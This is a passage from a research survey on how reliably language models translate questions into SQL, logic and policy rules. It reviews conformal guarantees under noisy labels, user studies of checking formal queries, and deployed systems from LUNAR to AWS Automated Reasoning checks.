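Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, examined how unreliable labels affect a conformal guarantee. They preregistered the main experiment, fixing the models, data and analysis before generating any results. Four models that specialize in SQL each wrote 50 queries for each of 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider. The researchers grouped the queries by result, took an answer from the largest group, and used that group's share as the confidence score. For each of 200 random splits, they set the confidence threshold on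 half of the questions to target a risk of 10% and measured the risk on the other half.

The guarantee held when the researchers labelled the queries in the usual way, by their results on the benchmark's single database, with an average risk of 9.5% to 10.0%. When they judged the same queries with the test suites of Zhong and colleagues, which use dozens of databases, the measured risk rose by 3.1 percentage points for one model and by 8.1 to 10.2 points for the other three.

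Two SQL experts also judged the 1,028 distinct answers that two of the models had given in one run. They had to execute each query, and they saw neither the reference query nor the confidence score. The table shows the risk for the same threshold under each set of labels:

| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's one database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
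| The two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The conformal method did what its proof requires, but it limited only the errors that the labels caught. With 254 calibration questions, it lowers the threshold until the labels mark 24 answers as wrong. If the labels miss another 24 wrong answers, the actual total is 48, and the true risk is almost 19%.

Stricter labels did not solve the problem, because the test suite still relies on the benchmark's reference queries, some of which are faulty. One searches for a student named Timmothy Ward in lower case, but the database stores the name with capitals. It finds nobody, so a query that returns his phone number counts as wrong. Another should find students who have both a cat and a dog, but it matches them by first name, so it can merge two students with the same first name. A query with the same flaw passes on every database. For the two models, the experts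 judged 18% and 15% of the answers the suite had accepted as wrong, and only about 37% and 36% of the answers it had rejected as wrong. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme had encountered a milder form of this dependence on labels. According to Liu, Qiao and colleagues, one of their parsers looked far better calibrated when they judged its queries by test suites than when the text had to match the reference.

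Liu, Qiao and colleagues also tried five other confidence scores, including two based only on token probabilities, and the risk was higher under the test suite with every one. The agreement score did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Among answers on which both experts gave the same verdict, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 56% of the time for XiYan-32B and 63% for Kwai-32B.

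The guarantee limits wrong answers to 10% of all questions, including those a model abstains on, so most of the answers a model gives can be wrong. In one control run, the researchers paired each question with the schema of an unrelated database, so that almost no correct answer was possible. One model abstained every time, but the other three answered 9% to 11% of the questions. Nearly all of these answers were wrong, yet the models stayed within the limit.

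The figures of 20.0% and 17.2% come from an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, and they cover two models, with one run each, on one family of benchmarks. All four models derive from Alibaba's Qwen, so other models may behave differently. The direction of the result is more secure, because the researchers tried nine ways of combining the experts' verdicts and handling answers the experts could not judge, and the experts' figure was always at least six points above the reported risk.

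### One sentence, two answers

Confidence in a query is only a summary of the alternatives, and a system could use the alternatives themselves. Suppose the parser gives a weight of 0.7 to the reading in which "contaminated" means contaminated. It gives the other 0.3 to a reading that maps the word to a "recalled" column, which shows that batch 2 was certainly recalled and batch 1 was not. Under the first reading the probability of a yes is 0.262. Under the second, the answer is yes unless A and B are both closed, which gives 0.95. Marginalizing over parses means averaging the two answers by their weights:

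P(yes) = Σ P(q | sentence) × P(q is true) = 0.7 × 0.262 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.47,

where q ranges over the candidate queries. Neither reading has a probability anywhere near 0.47. An official who sees only this figure might think that the evidence about contamination is evenly balanced, when in fact contamination is fairly unlikely and a recalled batch at an open clinic is almost certain. The Scientist AI design would have the same difficulty if the Predictor spread its probability over the readings of an ambiguous statement, as its designers want, and returned only the total.

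If nobody can find out which sense the official meant, the average is the right probability for a bet that pays out if the answer is yes in that sense. Averaging also makes little difference when the readings give nearly the same answer. But most decisions depend on a particular fact. If the official wants to protect patients from bacteria, the harm depends on contamination, and mixing in the probability of a recall distorts the estimate.

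When a few readings give clearly different answers, the system can report them separately. For example, it can give a probability of 0.26 that an open clinic received a contaminated batch and 0.95 that one received a recalled batch. This takes no extra computation, because computing the average requires both figures anyway, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. It is impractical when there are many readings, as with the question about national revenue in ARCS, which had 32.

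A clarifying question is worth asking when the answer could change a decision and the expected saving justifies the interruption. Suppose that holding back a delivery costs €1,000, and that failing to hold it costs €3,000 if the answer to the intended question is yes. Without asking, it is best to hold the delivery, since letting it go has an expected cost of 3,000 × 0.47, or about €1,400. If the official says they meant contamination, it is better to let the delivery go, at an expected cost of 3,000 × 0.262 = €786. If they meant recalls, holding is still best. The expected cost with a clarifying question is therefore 0.7 × 786 + 0.3 × 1,000 ≈ €850, so asking is worth up to about €150. It would be worth nothing if both readings led to the same choice.

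Averaging can also undo the consistency that formal queries provide. Suppose the official next asks whether *no* open clinic received a contaminated batch, and the parser now gives the two readings equal weight. The average is 0.5 × 0.738 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.39. This and the earlier 0.47 should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.86. Each query's answer is exact, but the weights changed between the questions. A system that averages has to assign its weights to meanings of the word and keep them fixed for the whole conversation.

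### Weighing rival models by their fit to data

A language model can also generate rival descriptions of the world, and there data can help to choose the weights. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, starts with an informal description t of a problem, some data x, and a quantity z to predict. A language model writes many probabilistic programs m, each of which defines a joint distribution over z and x. Together they define

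p(z, x, m | t) = p(m | t) × p(z, x | m).

The first factor is the probability that the language model writes program m, and the second comes from the program itself. Conditioning on the data and summing over the programs gives the prediction:

p(z | x, t) = Σ p(m | x, t) × p(z | x, m), with p(m | x, t) ∝ p(m | t) × p(x | m).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The term p(x | m), called the marginal likelihood, is the probability that the program assigned to the observed data before conditioning on them. A flat average weights each program only by how likely the language model is to write it. Summing over all possible programs is impossible, so Domke samples many of them and weights each one in proportion to an estimate of p(x | m). These weights don't need the factor p(m | t), because programs that the language model is more likely to write already appear more often in the sample.

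One of his examples asks whether it will rain tomorrow, given a record of 22 days. Rain fell on 8 of them, but wet and dry days came in runs, and the last three days were wet. Two simple models, worked out by hand, show the effect of the weighting. In one, the days are independent with an unknown chance of rain, and the predicted probability of rain is (8 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.375. In the other, each day repeats the previous day's weather with an unknown probability. The weather repeated in 17 of the 21 pairs of consecutive days, so the predicted probability of rain is (17 + 1) / (21 + 2) ≈ 0.78. (Domke's text counts 14 such pairs, but the data printed with it contain 17.) A plain average of the two predictions is 0.58. But if the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the record is about 28 times as probable under the second model as under the first, and weighting the predictions accordingly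 gives 0.77.

Domke's system had Llama 3.3 70B write 1,024 programs, of which 960 ran. The unweighted average of their answers was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, with almost all the weight on one program that linked the weather over several days. Domke doesn't report the weather for the 23rd day, so the example shows how the method works but not how accurate it is. In two of his other examples, on opinion polls and city temperatures, the weighted average was not obviously better than the unweighted one. It was clearly better in a problem about the density of gold along a rod, at least with 150 observations, although only 71 of the 16,384 programs ran.

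Most of the weight often goes to a single program, even when several predict about equally well. If one program assigns each of 20 independent observations 1.5 times the probability that another does, its weight is more than 3,000 times as large. That is appropriate if one of the programs is true, but a language model may not have written a true one. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, therefore leave out one observation at a time and choose the weights that give the omitted observations the highest probability under the mixture, with a penalty for moving far from Domke's weights.

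Bhide and colleagues compared the methods on expected losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in US counties, using 20 counties to fit the programs and 10 to test them. Domke's weighting put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program each time. The new method spread the weight over two or three programs, for example 59% and 41% for floods, yet its predictions scored almost exactly the same. It gives a less one-sided picture of which programs are plausible, but Bhide and colleagues say their tests do not show that the new weights measure the real uncertainty.

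It is tempting to use the same weighting to choose between readings of a question, but a query makes no prediction about the data. In a system that is unsure of both the question and the world, the two kinds of uncertainty enter in different places:

P(yes | t, x) = Σ P(q | t) × [Σ P(m | t, x) × P(q is true | m, x)].

The data x affect the weights of the models m in the inner sum and the truth of q within each model, but they do not change P(q | t), the weights of the readings. For example, a laboratory report might make it more likely that batch 2 is contaminated, and so raise the answer to the contamination query, but it would not show whether the official had asked about contamination or recalls.

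Some facts can be evidence about the intended question, but only through what they suggest about the person who asked it. If everyone at the health authority already knows that batch 2 was recalled, the official has little reason to ask about recalls, so the system should give that reading less weight. To do this, it needs a model of what the official knows and wants to find out, and none of the programs about contaminated batches contains one.

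## Experiments on whether people can check a formal query

People can read a formal query before they rely on its answer, but this helps only if they notice when the query is wrong. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time, as easy for humans to interpret. None of the papers had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

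Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and the specification set rules for its moves, for instance that it must reach a certain square by a certain time. Participants chose one of three answers:

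- The specification is valid, because blue wins with every plan that obeys it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The 45% doesn't measure how often participants could tell valid specifications from invalid ones, because a participant who recognized an invalid specification but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

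Participants tended to approve the specifications they were shown. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people stopped after finding one winning plan, when they should have considered every plan. Someone checking the official's question about contaminated batches could make a similar mistake. If they imagine a single open clinic that received a contaminated batch, the correct query and the faulty one about "every open clinic" both return true, so the faulty one looks correct.

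Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred indented English text, but neither replacing the symbols with it nor presenting the rules as a decision tree made a significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

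The task was harder than comparing a query with a sentence, because participants also had to work out what the rules implied for the whole game. They had only a short introduction and a few practice questions. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well people would check SQL, but the tendency to approve could well appear with SQL too.

### Misreading "until" and "always"

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make when reading temporal logic. They began the project after two of them attended a talk whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students in an applied logic course over several years and 29 researchers who already knew the logic.

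The word "until" caused many of the errors. In this logic, "x until y" is true only if y eventually happens and x holds up to that point. For example, if a vaccine vial must be "refrigerated until used" and nobody ever uses it, the rule is broken even if the vial stays refrigerated. In the last round of the study, nine of the 11 students missed the requirement that y eventually happens when they translated formulas into English. Some participants also thought that x has to stop when y begins.

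Another common mistake was assuming an "always" that the formula did not contain. In English, "If a batch arrives, staff test it the next day" sounds like a general rule. Without "always", the formula applies only to the first day, so a batch that arrives on the second day may go untested.

In the two later student surveys, 23% and 24% of the translations from logic into English were wrong, compared with 15% for the researchers. Writing formulas from English sentences was harder, with error rates of 47% in both student surveys and 28% among the researchers. Some of the formulas counted as wrong fitted a reasonable reading of the sentence that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. They also chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round, so the error rates for typical formulas are probably lower. Even so, it seems safer to have people read a parser's formula than write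 their own.

### Checking SQL that a language model wrote

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, compared checking queries with writing them. They hired 20 freelancers who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Field trials in the 1970s and 1980s had used novices. Ten of the freelancers wrote the SQL themselves, and the other ten used a commercial system, built on GPT-4o, that wrote queries they could read and edit before running.

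The language interface cut the time per question by 31%, but its users got 46% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The data are consistent with anything from a 39-point loss in accuracy to a 2-point gain. One participant's system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that session, the scores were 50% and 64%. Overall, the two groups produced correct answers at nearly the same rate, 4.6 an hour with the language interface and 4.2 without it.

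Most of the wrong queries ran normally and returned a plausible result. This was true of 34 of the 65 wrong queries written with the language interface and 26 of the 43 in the other group. For example, one question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people using the language interface submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and Ansel Adams. It returned 39, a plausible number, instead of 21.

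Participants' approving comments did not detectably predict correct answers in either group, though Ipeirotis and Zheng could analyse spoken comments from only 11 people. Expressions of confusion were a better predictor. With the language interface, participants got 31% of the questions right when they had voiced confusion and 67% when they had not.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write better SQL, so today's users would probably have fewer errors to catch. The study doesn't show whether they would catch a larger share. Participants also received a fixed fee whether or not their answers were right, and they were given hints about which columns to use, so people with unclear questions and high stakes might behave differently.

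### Tools for finding and repairing errors

In a 2023 study, which *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) also covers, Ning and colleagues tested whether several tools helped people repair SQL that a model had written. The tools explained the query step by step, drew it as a graph, or asked the user questions about it. In the comparison condition, users edited the SQL directly. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, none of the tools significantly improved overall accuracy or speed. Participants liked the step-by-step explanations best and the question-and-answer dialogue least, because the dialogue often introduced new errors.

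A year later, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) reported much better results in *SQLucid*. Their tool turns each part of a query into a numbered step in English. Users can click on a step to see the rows it produces. If a step is wrong, they rewrite it in their own words and the system changes the SQL to match. In the paper's example, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022 and finds the step "Keep the records where month is January". She changes the step to cover January to March and adds another for the year.

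Tian and colleagues tested SQLucid on 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL. Each person also tried two earlier tools, MISP and DIY, and had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight questions.

| Tool | How users correct a query | Questions completed, out of 8 | Completed questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | Answer multiple-choice questions | 3.0 | 56% |
| DIY | Change words in drop-down menus | 5.4 | 67% |
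| SQLucid | Rewrite the steps in English | 6.6 | 85% |

The percentages leave out questions that participants skipped or never reached. Out of all eight questions, participants got about 5.6 right with SQLucid, 3.5 with DIY and 1.6 with MISP, so the omission does not explain SQLucid's lead. People who had never used SQL did almost as well with SQLucid as the experts, though there were only five experts. Participants still accepted a wrong query in 15% of the questions they completed with SQLucid.

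The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Only Ning and colleagues compared tools with direct editing of SQL. MISP and DIY were among the tools that showed no significant gain in that earlier study, so SQLucid's lead over them doesn't show that it beats direct editing. Half of Tian and colleagues' participants couldn't have edited SQL at all, and they had the most to gain from an explanation.

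The errors also differed. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that Ning and colleagues attributed their result mainly to the difficulty of the errors, which came from the best models of the time. In the SQLucid study, the first query was already right about half the time. Tian and colleagues blame the limited ways users of the earlier tools could correct a query. For example, a drop-down menu lets users replace one column with another but not add a missing condition.

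The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment only restated the formulas, whereas SQLucid also lets a user who does not understand how a step joins two tables look at the joined rows. This may be why SQLucid's explanations helped and the English text did not, although the tasks were too different to be sure. The researchers who designed SQLucid also tested it, and its model was far less accurate than current ones, which left more errors to repair.

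### Choosing an answer instead of a query

If results on data are easier for people to judge than formulas, a system can hide the formulas. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system, called APEL. A language model generates many candidate queries for a question. APEL then searches for a small database on which the most likely candidates return different results, and a person picks the correct result.

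Suppose the parser has three candidate queries for *Did any open clinic receive a contaminated batch?* It gives the correct query a probability of 0.5, a version about "every open clinic" 0.3, and a version that leaves out "open" 0.2. The system invents a database with two open clinics, East and West, and one contaminated batch, which went only to East. The "every" query returns no and the other two return yes. The official sees the tables and the two possible answers, and chooses yes.

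People make mistakes, so APEL lowers the probability of the rejected candidates without eliminating them. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a person picks the right answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, the chance of choosing the right one is 0.7 + 0.3 / 2 = 0.85. The system multiplies the probability of each candidate that agrees with the official's answer by 0.85 and the others by 0.15, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

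The second database has an open clinic that received only a clean batch and a closed clinic that received a contaminated one. Only the query without "open" returns yes. The official chooses no, and the probabilities change again:

| Candidate query | At the start | After the first choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some open clinic received a contaminated batch | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
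| Every open clinic received one | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Some clinic, open or closed, received one | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

APEL asks each person up to three questions and stops early if a candidate's probability passes 0.9, so here it would ask another question. The official never has to judge a probability such as 0.262, because the invented databases contain only definite facts. The engine can compute the probability from the real records afterwards.

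Zhong and colleagues tried this with 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. They covered 240 questions from the Spider benchmark, using example databases that averaged about eight rows. The students chose the right answer only 72% of the time, but APEL combined choices from several databases and usually from more than one student. The query it selected was correct for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for the language model's first choice and 75% for the database experts who originally annotated Spider.

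The experts did better on easy questions (93% against 83%), while the students with APEL did better on hard ones (73% against 63%). Some of the experts' errors are hard to see in the SQL but obvious in an example. For instance, one query was supposed to list every singer and how many concerts each had given, but it left out singers who had given none.

The comparison may favour APEL slightly, because two of its developers used the same system to establish the correct answers. They changed 61 of the 240 original queries but kept the original whenever the question was ambiguous, and the corresponding author of Spider endorsed the corrections.

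The method can only choose among the queries that the language model wrote, and for 12% of the questions none of them was right. The students also had no button for questions that the database couldn't answer. One question was which recording company was founded first, but the table had founding years only for orchestras. A participant pointed this out in a comment box, but the system didn't use the comment. The intent gap in the official's question has a similar cause. The tables have no column for returned batches, so no example built from them could show a clinic that sent its contaminated batch back unopened.

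*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a similar method to find formulas in temporal logic. The system shows a "teacher" short sequences of events that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, and the teacher says whether each sequence is acceptable. The system identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, and on average it needed fewer than seven sequences beyond an initial ten. But the teacher was a program that had been given the correct formula. The system discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake would remove the correct one. In one example it needed 16 answers, and a person who is right 95% of the time would have a 44% chance of getting them all right.

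### Clarification with real users

Tests of clarification such as ARCS simulate a user who knows exactly which reading they want, but real users are often unsure. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PLEASQLARIFY*, tested an interface that generates about 50 candidate queries, groups them by their results, and asks the user whether to include the parts that best separate the groups. Users can also see the alternatives on a map and the table each would return.

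The 12 participants, all of whom knew some SQL, worked on ambiguous questions about small film databases. Four said they had not realized that a question was ambiguous until the interface showed them other readings. One had asked for films "lasting 2 hours" and only then wondered whether this meant exactly two hours or at least two.

Participants completed 84.4% of the tasks, counting partial solutions. But seven of the 12 failed at least once to find the interpretation they had started with, and settled on another they considered satisfactory. Five reported finding alternatives they liked better than their original idea. We can't tell from the study who improved their question and who just accepted what they were offered, but some may have just accepted it, given the tendency to approve in Siu and colleagues' experiment. One participant described the experience as "validating more, rather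 than being in control". There was no control group, so we also don't know how many would have got what they wanted by simply rephrasing the question.

### Untrained people and unknown answers

Some of these experiments included people without training in formal languages, but those people could always see the information they needed to find the right answer. The capture-the-flag players could see the whole board, SQLucid's users could browse the database, and the students who used APEL worked with a handful of rows. The official has no such information, because nobody at the health authority knows whether batch 2 is contaminated. A user who doubts the count of 39 Adams can scroll through the names, but an official who gets a probability of 0 from the faulty "every" query has no list to check and may be relieved by the result.

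Checking by example looks the most promising for such questions, because a person can judge an invented case without knowing the real answer. They must still decide what their own words cover, and the examples must be small enough to understand at a glance. Examples about clinics and batches can be that small, but a question about a financial crisis might need an example with many more facts before the candidate queries gave different answers.

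A direct test would give untrained officials both correct and mistranslated queries about facts that nobody has yet established, and count how many of the mistranslated ones they approve. Many of the queries would have to be wrong, because if 90% were right, an official who approved everything without reading it would score 90%.

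## What deployed question-answering systems have shown

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions, but people who use a system at work ask their own questions in their own words. The LUNAR interface was an early attempt to serve such users. NASA funded it so that geologists could query chemical analyses of moon rocks from the Apollo missions without learning how the database stored them.

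*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes how LUNAR worked. The system used a grammar to find the structure of a question and a set of rules to turn that structure into a small "disposable program", which it ran once on the data. A geologist could ask "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" without knowing that the database used the code TYPEAS for those rocks and AL2O3 for the aluminum measurements. The program had to find the TYPEAS samples, collect their AL2O3 measurements and compute the average.

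The language of these programs was also a version of predicate logic. Woods took from philosophy the idea that a sentence's meaning is its truth condition, and he represented each truth condition as a procedure for checking it. "Some sample contains magnetite" becomes a search through the samples for one with magnetite. To show that the method did not depend on a database's layout, he had earlier used it to answer questions about his own parser's grammar.

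At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as faulty dictionary entries, and 10% because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation. The geologists had no instructions about phrasing, and their questions were typed in exactly as asked. However, the demonstration excluded comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions about anything outside the database. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* puts the total at 111 questions and reports that LUNAR performed much worse on questions from people who were not geologists. Woods writes that LUNAR was never fully tested in operational use.

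### A year in a city planning office

In 1978 the planning department of White Plains, New York, used IBM's Transformational Question Answering system (TQA) to query records on about 10,000 parcels of land. Damerau published the results in 1981 in *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System*, which lists all 788 questions.

One example was "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?" (During the gasoline shortage of 1974, the staff had searched the records by hand for gas stations, so that police could direct traffic there.) The parser found two possible structures, because "in traffic zone 579" could belong to "the gas stations" or to the whole sentence, but only the first led to a complete analysis. In that analysis the predicate "located" appeared twice, once for "where" and once for "in". The database had no such column, so further rules changed one to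 the address and the other to the traffic zone. "Gas station" became land use code 553. In simplified notation, the logical form was

{address(x) : traffic_zone(x) = 579 ∧ land_use(x) = 553}

and TQA returned five addresses.

TQA completed 513 of the 788 queries, or 65%. It failed to parse 147. In 119 cases a word was missing from its dictionary, but users could replace the word and continue. A query counted as completed whenever TQA searched the database and gave a response, including the 61 times the response was "nothing in the data base".

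That response was usually right, but it sometimes came from a misunderstanding. TQA displayed its internal term GAS_STATION on the screen, and users sometimes copied it as "Gas Station". The capital letters made TQA treat it as a name and search for a landowner called Gas Station. It correctly found none, but the users had been asking about gas stations.

Damerau warns against strong claims based on the success rate. The developers repaired the system throughout the year, and users who got stuck could phone them for a better wording. If that wording worked, the log recorded another success. One member of the department asked most of the questions. In May and June, someone checking figures for a report repeatedly asked the same question about different house types and zones. Use fell from 180 queries in March to 8 in December, mainly because a new director gave the planning work to outside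 consultants.

### Wrong wording or missing data

*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) compared SQL with an English interface called NLS. Deans and other staff at New York University's business school told one of eight paid assistants what they needed to know about alumni and their donations, and the assistant tried to get it from the database. After about six weeks, each assistant switched to the other language. The assistants worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries.

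| Measure | English (NLS) | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved essentially correctly, first period | 5% | 39% |
| Tasks solved essentially correctly, second period | 30% | 50% |
| Average queries per task | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Average length of a query, in words and symbols | 10.6 | 34.2 |
| Average time per task | 120 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Sessions where the assistant "couldn't figure out" how to do it | 52% | 20% |

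Over both periods, the assistants solved 44% of the tasks with SQL and 17% with NLS. The second period is the fairer comparison because the developers didn't fix several bugs in NLS until near the end of the first. By then the gap had narrowed to about four tasks out of 20 in each language, which could partly be chance. One assistant accounted for more than half of the successes with NLS, and noisy telephone lines made both languages harder to use. In an earlier test on paper, the two languages had done about equally well.

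All eight assistants preferred SQL. They complained that slightly rewording a working NLS question could make it fail, and that they could not tell why. About a quarter of the NLS tasks could not be fully answered with any wording, because the data were missing or NLS lacked a necessary function. When a question failed, the assistant therefore had to guess whether to rephrase it or give up. Assistants rephrased after 37% of failed queries with NLS and 20% with SQL. With SQL they more often retried the same query, usually to correct a mistake in it.

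The official with the clinic records could get stuck in the same way. An early interface might reject *Which clinics got bad batches?* because its vocabulary lacks the word "bad", because it doesn't connect "got" with deliveries, or because the database contains no laboratory results. The question is good English in all three cases, so the official can't tell from its wording what went wrong. Someone who writes SQL can check the schema for a contamination column.

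Language models have largely removed the first two obstacles, since they can handle almost any wording. But they often write a query even when the data can't answer the question, so a user may not realize that anything is missing. The official could have the same problem with the Predictor in the Scientist AI design, since a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it.

### Text-to-SQL inside companies

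Several companies have reported on systems that their own staff use. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that writes SQL and is used by over 300 people a week at LinkedIn. The company has millions of tables, many of which overlap, and the same term can mean different things to different teams. "Click-through rate", for example, refers to one figure for the notifications team and another for the search team. The chatbot therefore starts from the user's place in the organization and the tables that the user and close colleagues have queried. It narrows these down to 20 tables and then to seven, writes a query, and has the database check it.

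This check catches nonexistent tables and columns, which the chatbot gets up to two chances to fix, but the check misses nonexistent values. If a column recorded contaminated batches as "FAIL", a query that searched it for "contaminated" would pass the check and return nothing. The user would get the same false "nothing in the data base" as the planners who typed "Gas Station".

Experts judged 53% of the LinkedIn chatbot's responses to internal test questions correct or close to correct. The best score on the BIRD benchmark at the time was 76%, but the two figures measure different things. "Close to correct" is also a generous standard for anyone who needs the answer, because a query that leaves out the condition "open" is close to correct but could send the official to a closed clinic. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a newer model would probably do better, though it would still need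 definitions of the terms LinkedIn's teams use.

Chen and colleagues designed the chatbot mainly for people who know business charts but know little about SQL or the underlying data. These users would struggle to check a query, so the chatbot also shows them an explanation, the tables it used and a list of assumptions to verify. After the launch, it turned out that users also wanted help finding tables, understanding code and repairing their own queries.

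Pinterest has measured how often its analysts accept the first query its system writes. ZenML's *Text-to-SQL System with RAG-Enhanced Table Selection*, a summary of the company's report, states that the acceptance rate rose from 20% to over 40% as the system matured, and that analysts finished their SQL tasks 35% faster. In a later article, Pinterest calls the successor its most widely adopted AI agent, in a company with more than 2,500 analytical users and 100,000 analytical tables. According to Chen and colleagues, Uber instead reported a 50% overlap between the tables its system chose and the correct ones.

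All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Acceptance differs from accuracy, because an analyst may accept a query with a hidden mistake or reject a correct one after thinking of a better question. Part of Pinterest's improvement may have come from analysts learning which questions the system could handle.

### Checking answers against a written policy

Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, sells a tool that translates rules into logic and then checks a chatbot's answers against them. It made these "Automated Reasoning checks" generally available in August 2025. A customer starts by uploading a document, such as a company's rules on tickets. As AWS describes the process, the system picks out the key concepts, divides the text into small units, translates each unit into formal logic, checks the translations and combines them into one model. One sample rule is that customers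 must email spelling corrections to the name on a ticket within 24 hours of buying it. In logic, this could become

correction_allowed → (by_email ∧ hours_since_purchase ≤ 24)

If a chatbot then tells a passenger to phone in a correction two days later, the checker can prove that the answer conflicts with the rule. But it must first translate the chatbot's answer into the same variables, and this step can also introduce a parse error.

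*VERAFI* (2025) traces the method to research by Bayless and colleagues. In that research, a language model translates the policy into SMT-LIB, a standard format for programs that test whether logical formulas can all be true together. Each rule is stored with a plain-language version, which should help reviewers who can't read the logic.

The customer, not AWS, decides whether the translated rules are right, and can edit and test the rules and variables before any chatbot uses them. AWS's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* suggests that subject experts build test sets and rerun them when the policy or the chatbot changes. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defined the policy. A proof that an answer obeys the rules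 is therefore only as reliable as the customer's review of those rules, and people tend to approve the formulas they are shown.

The checker also ignores anything the policy has no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is fake, the checker might call this valid. TQA at least alerted its users to words it did not know, but here a missing variable can lead to an approval. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) adds that the method cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit decisions that need human judgement.

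AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and was still advertising the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is the vendor's own claim, and "up to" makes it a best case. It could mean either that the checker recognizes 99% of correct answers or that 99% of the answers it passes are correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct. Under the first reading, the checker passes 891 correct answers, but it could also pass any number of the 100 wrong ones. Under the second, few wrong answers get through, but the checker might pass only 200 answers in total. A bank that wants to keep false statements from its customers needs the second kind of accuracy, and it also needs to know how many correct answers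 the checker would hold back.

### What usage records miss

A system's success rate can rise without any improvement in the system if users learn to avoid wording it can't handle. The White Plains planners stopped using "each" and most personal pronouns because they knew TQA did not handle them. Suppose 30 of every 100 questions use "each" and always fail, and the system answers 80% of the others, for a success rate of 56%. Once users stop using "each", the rate rises to 80%, but some users may have stopped asking those questions instead of rewording them, and the log would not show this.

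Logs also do not record errors that users fail to notice. The planners knew their records well and often knew the codes by heart, so they could probably recognize an odd list of addresses. LinkedIn's chatbot serves people who hardly know the data, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that its answers are right. A more informative test would be to have experts check a random sample of the queries that users accepted against the data and, where possible, ask the users what they had wanted to know.

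Publication also biases the evidence toward systems that succeeded. LinkedIn and Pinterest wrote about products their staff had adopted, and AWS was advertising something it sells. Jarke and colleagues published a poor result for the English interface, but they worked at a university. A company that abandons a similar chatbot after three months has little reason to publish how often it was wrong.

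## The record of Cyc and other hand-built ontologies

The planners in White Plains and the analysts at LinkedIn queried existing records. Such records leave out common knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing that knowledge down. The result, Cyc, is an ontology, a formal account of the kinds of things that exist and the rules that hold for them. People wrote its rules by hand for four decades.

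Stephen Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) describes Lenat's plan to encode knowledge about the world as statements of logic and combine them to derive conclusions. Lenat did not expect to rely on manual entry forever. According to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start to learn by reading ordinary texts and running its own experiments.

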